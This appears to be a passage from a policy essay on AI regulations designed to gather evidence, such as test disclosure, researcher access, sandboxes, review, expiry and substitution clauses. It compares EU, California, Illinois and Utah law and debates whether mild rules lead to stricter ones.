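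The study didn't measure whether the evidence changed any rule. Tran and colleagues mention an analysis of 854 federal rules in which agencies cited comments but left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. A call for comments is also a poor way to get evidence that only companies have. A university may know nothing about a developer's unpublished tests, even if it cites eight times as many articles.

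### How evidence-seeking rules work

Evidence-seeking rules are meant mainly to produce information about risks or what reduces them. Some require developers to reveal what they know. Others are clauses that make a rule easier to learn from and correct.

**Disclosure of test results** lets outsiders compare developers and check their claims. Casper and colleagues also expect that if courts could compare one developer's documents with its competitors', a developer with poor safety practices would have a reason to improve them. A legal duty to keep records also counters the advice not to write dangers down. But fear of lawsuits can make the records less candid, so disclosure works best when the rule specifies which tests to report, including those that went badly.

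Giving outside researchers access to a model produces evidence that its developer did not select. Companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, so researchers who test those safeguards may lose access or face legal action. In 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a "safe harbour", which would protect people who follow agreed rules and responsibly report what they find.

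**Regulatory sandboxes** are supervised trials under relaxed rules. A company and a regulator agree on what the company will test, how long the trial will last, what protections will be in place and which penalties the regulator will waive. The regulator watches the trial and writes up the lessons. To learn whether a requirement works, the regulator could randomly choose half of the participants to follow it and excuse the others. This is acceptable only when the possible harms are small and reversible. Companies that volunteer may also be more careful than the rest, so the results may not apply to other companies.

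Staggered start dates help researchers only if a rule applies to some developers before others. If one duty starts for all developers in January and another starts for all of them a year later, developers get time to prepare, but researchers learn nothing extra.

**Review and expiry clauses** make a bad rule easier to remove. A review clause requires officials to examine the rule, which stays in force unless somebody changes it. An expiry clause ends the rule unless the legislature renews it. In the example above, being able to remove a failed rule after a year raised the value of adopting it from $20 million to $74 million. But an expiry clause can also end a good rule if the legislature deadlocks, and companies may put off spending on safety if they expect the rule to lapse. The clause is more useful if the law specifies which data officials must collect and what result would justify renewal.

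**Substitution** lets a company replace a required safeguard with another that it shows is just as safe. The test comparing the two has to be large enough to detect a difference in safety. Suppose the required filter lets through 5% of attacks, and the regulator will accept a substitute that lets through at most two percentage points more. The company would need to try about 1,500 attacks on each filter to have an 80% chance of showing that an equally good substitute qualifies. A test with 50 attacks on each would probably find no significant difference even if the substitute were clearly worse.

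### What the current laws contain

Casper and colleagues listed 15 evidence-seeking measures and checked seven jurisdictions for them in February 2025. The European Union had nine in full and five in part. The United States had one, a government AI safety institute. American states have since added several others.

The table covers the tools described above. Utah appears because its 2024 AI law, which mostly concerns consumer protection, has two clauses that SB 53 lacks.

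| Tool | European Union | US states |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of test results | Signatories of the Code report on each model to the AI Office | California requires public transparency reports |
| Access for outsiders | The Code provides for free access for some independent evaluators | Auditors in Illinois will see unredacted documents |
| Sandboxes | The AI Act requires each member state to have at least one | Utah offers reduced penalties during agreed trials |
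| Staggered dates | Duties on general-purpose models came a year before fines | Frameworks and audits in Illinois start a year after the rest |
| Review | The Commission must evaluate the Act regularly and can change the computing threshold | A California agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of who is covered |
| Expiry | None for the Act as a whole | Utah's law has an expiry date; SB 53 has none |
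| Substitution | Signatories may replace listed security measures with others that meet the same objective | California may accept equivalent federal incident reporting |

Most of these clauses produce less evidence than they could. The dates are staggered by duty rather than by developer, so researchers have no comparison group. California reviews each year which companies the law covers, but not whether its requirements work.

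None of the clauses seems to have led a regulator to change or drop a safety requirement for frontier developers. It is too early for many of them to have done so. California's first recommendations, for example, are due on January 1, 2027. The state's experts have already proposed stricter rules, but Newsom convened them by executive order after the incidents of 2026, outside the review that SB 53 requires.

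Utah comes closer, with a law that was due to expire in May 2025. That spring, legislators extended it to 2027 and narrowed its disclosure rule, so that licensed professionals had to tell clients they were dealing with AI only in high-risk interactions. The expiry date gave legislators an occasion to reconsider the law, but it is unclear how much they relied on evidence about its effects.

### A first step or a substitute

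Rules meant to gather evidence are usually mild, and people who want strict regulation disagree about whether mild rules help. Dickens, who favours an international ban on superintelligent AI, thinks they help on balance. Safety tests and whistleblowers could reveal alarming behaviour in time for governments to act, and regulators will need to know who can build advanced AI before they can restrict it. Passing a small rule might also make politicians more willing to pass a larger one.

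Passing a weak bill might use up legislators' appetite for regulation, because they can say they have already dealt with the problem. Campaigners also have limited time, and working on a weak bill leaves them less of it for a strong one. Dickens doesn't think this tradeoff always applies. Supporting SB 53 in public, for example, took nothing away from a stricter bill, because none was competing with it.

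He looked for research on whether small rules lead to bigger ones and found it inconclusive. The most rigorous work he found was a 1983 review of studies on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. The results were mixed, and some showed the opposite effect. The studies concerned individual persuasion, so even a clear result would have been weak evidence about legislatures.

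Some opponents of regulation resist even reporting duties because they believe one rule leads to another. Casper and colleagues reply that if reports lead to stricter rules, it will be because the information in them persuaded policymakers. This is a good answer to people who say they are only waiting for evidence, but it is less reassuring to a company that expects officials to overreact to an alarming but unrepresentative incident.

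Judging by events since 2025, California's SB 53 seems more like a first step toward stricter rules than a substitute for them. Illinois went further than California, and California's experts now want to go further still. But the incidents of 2026 could have prompted the later proposals even without SB 53. Once enough states have voted on mild bills, researchers could test this by comparing states where one narrowly passed with states where one narrowly failed.

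A weak rule can also directly replace stronger ones. For example, if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with mild requirements, the act could block stricter state rules and leave researchers with fewer laws to compare. Lori Trahan has proposed softening the act's clause on state laws, which would avoid much of that loss.
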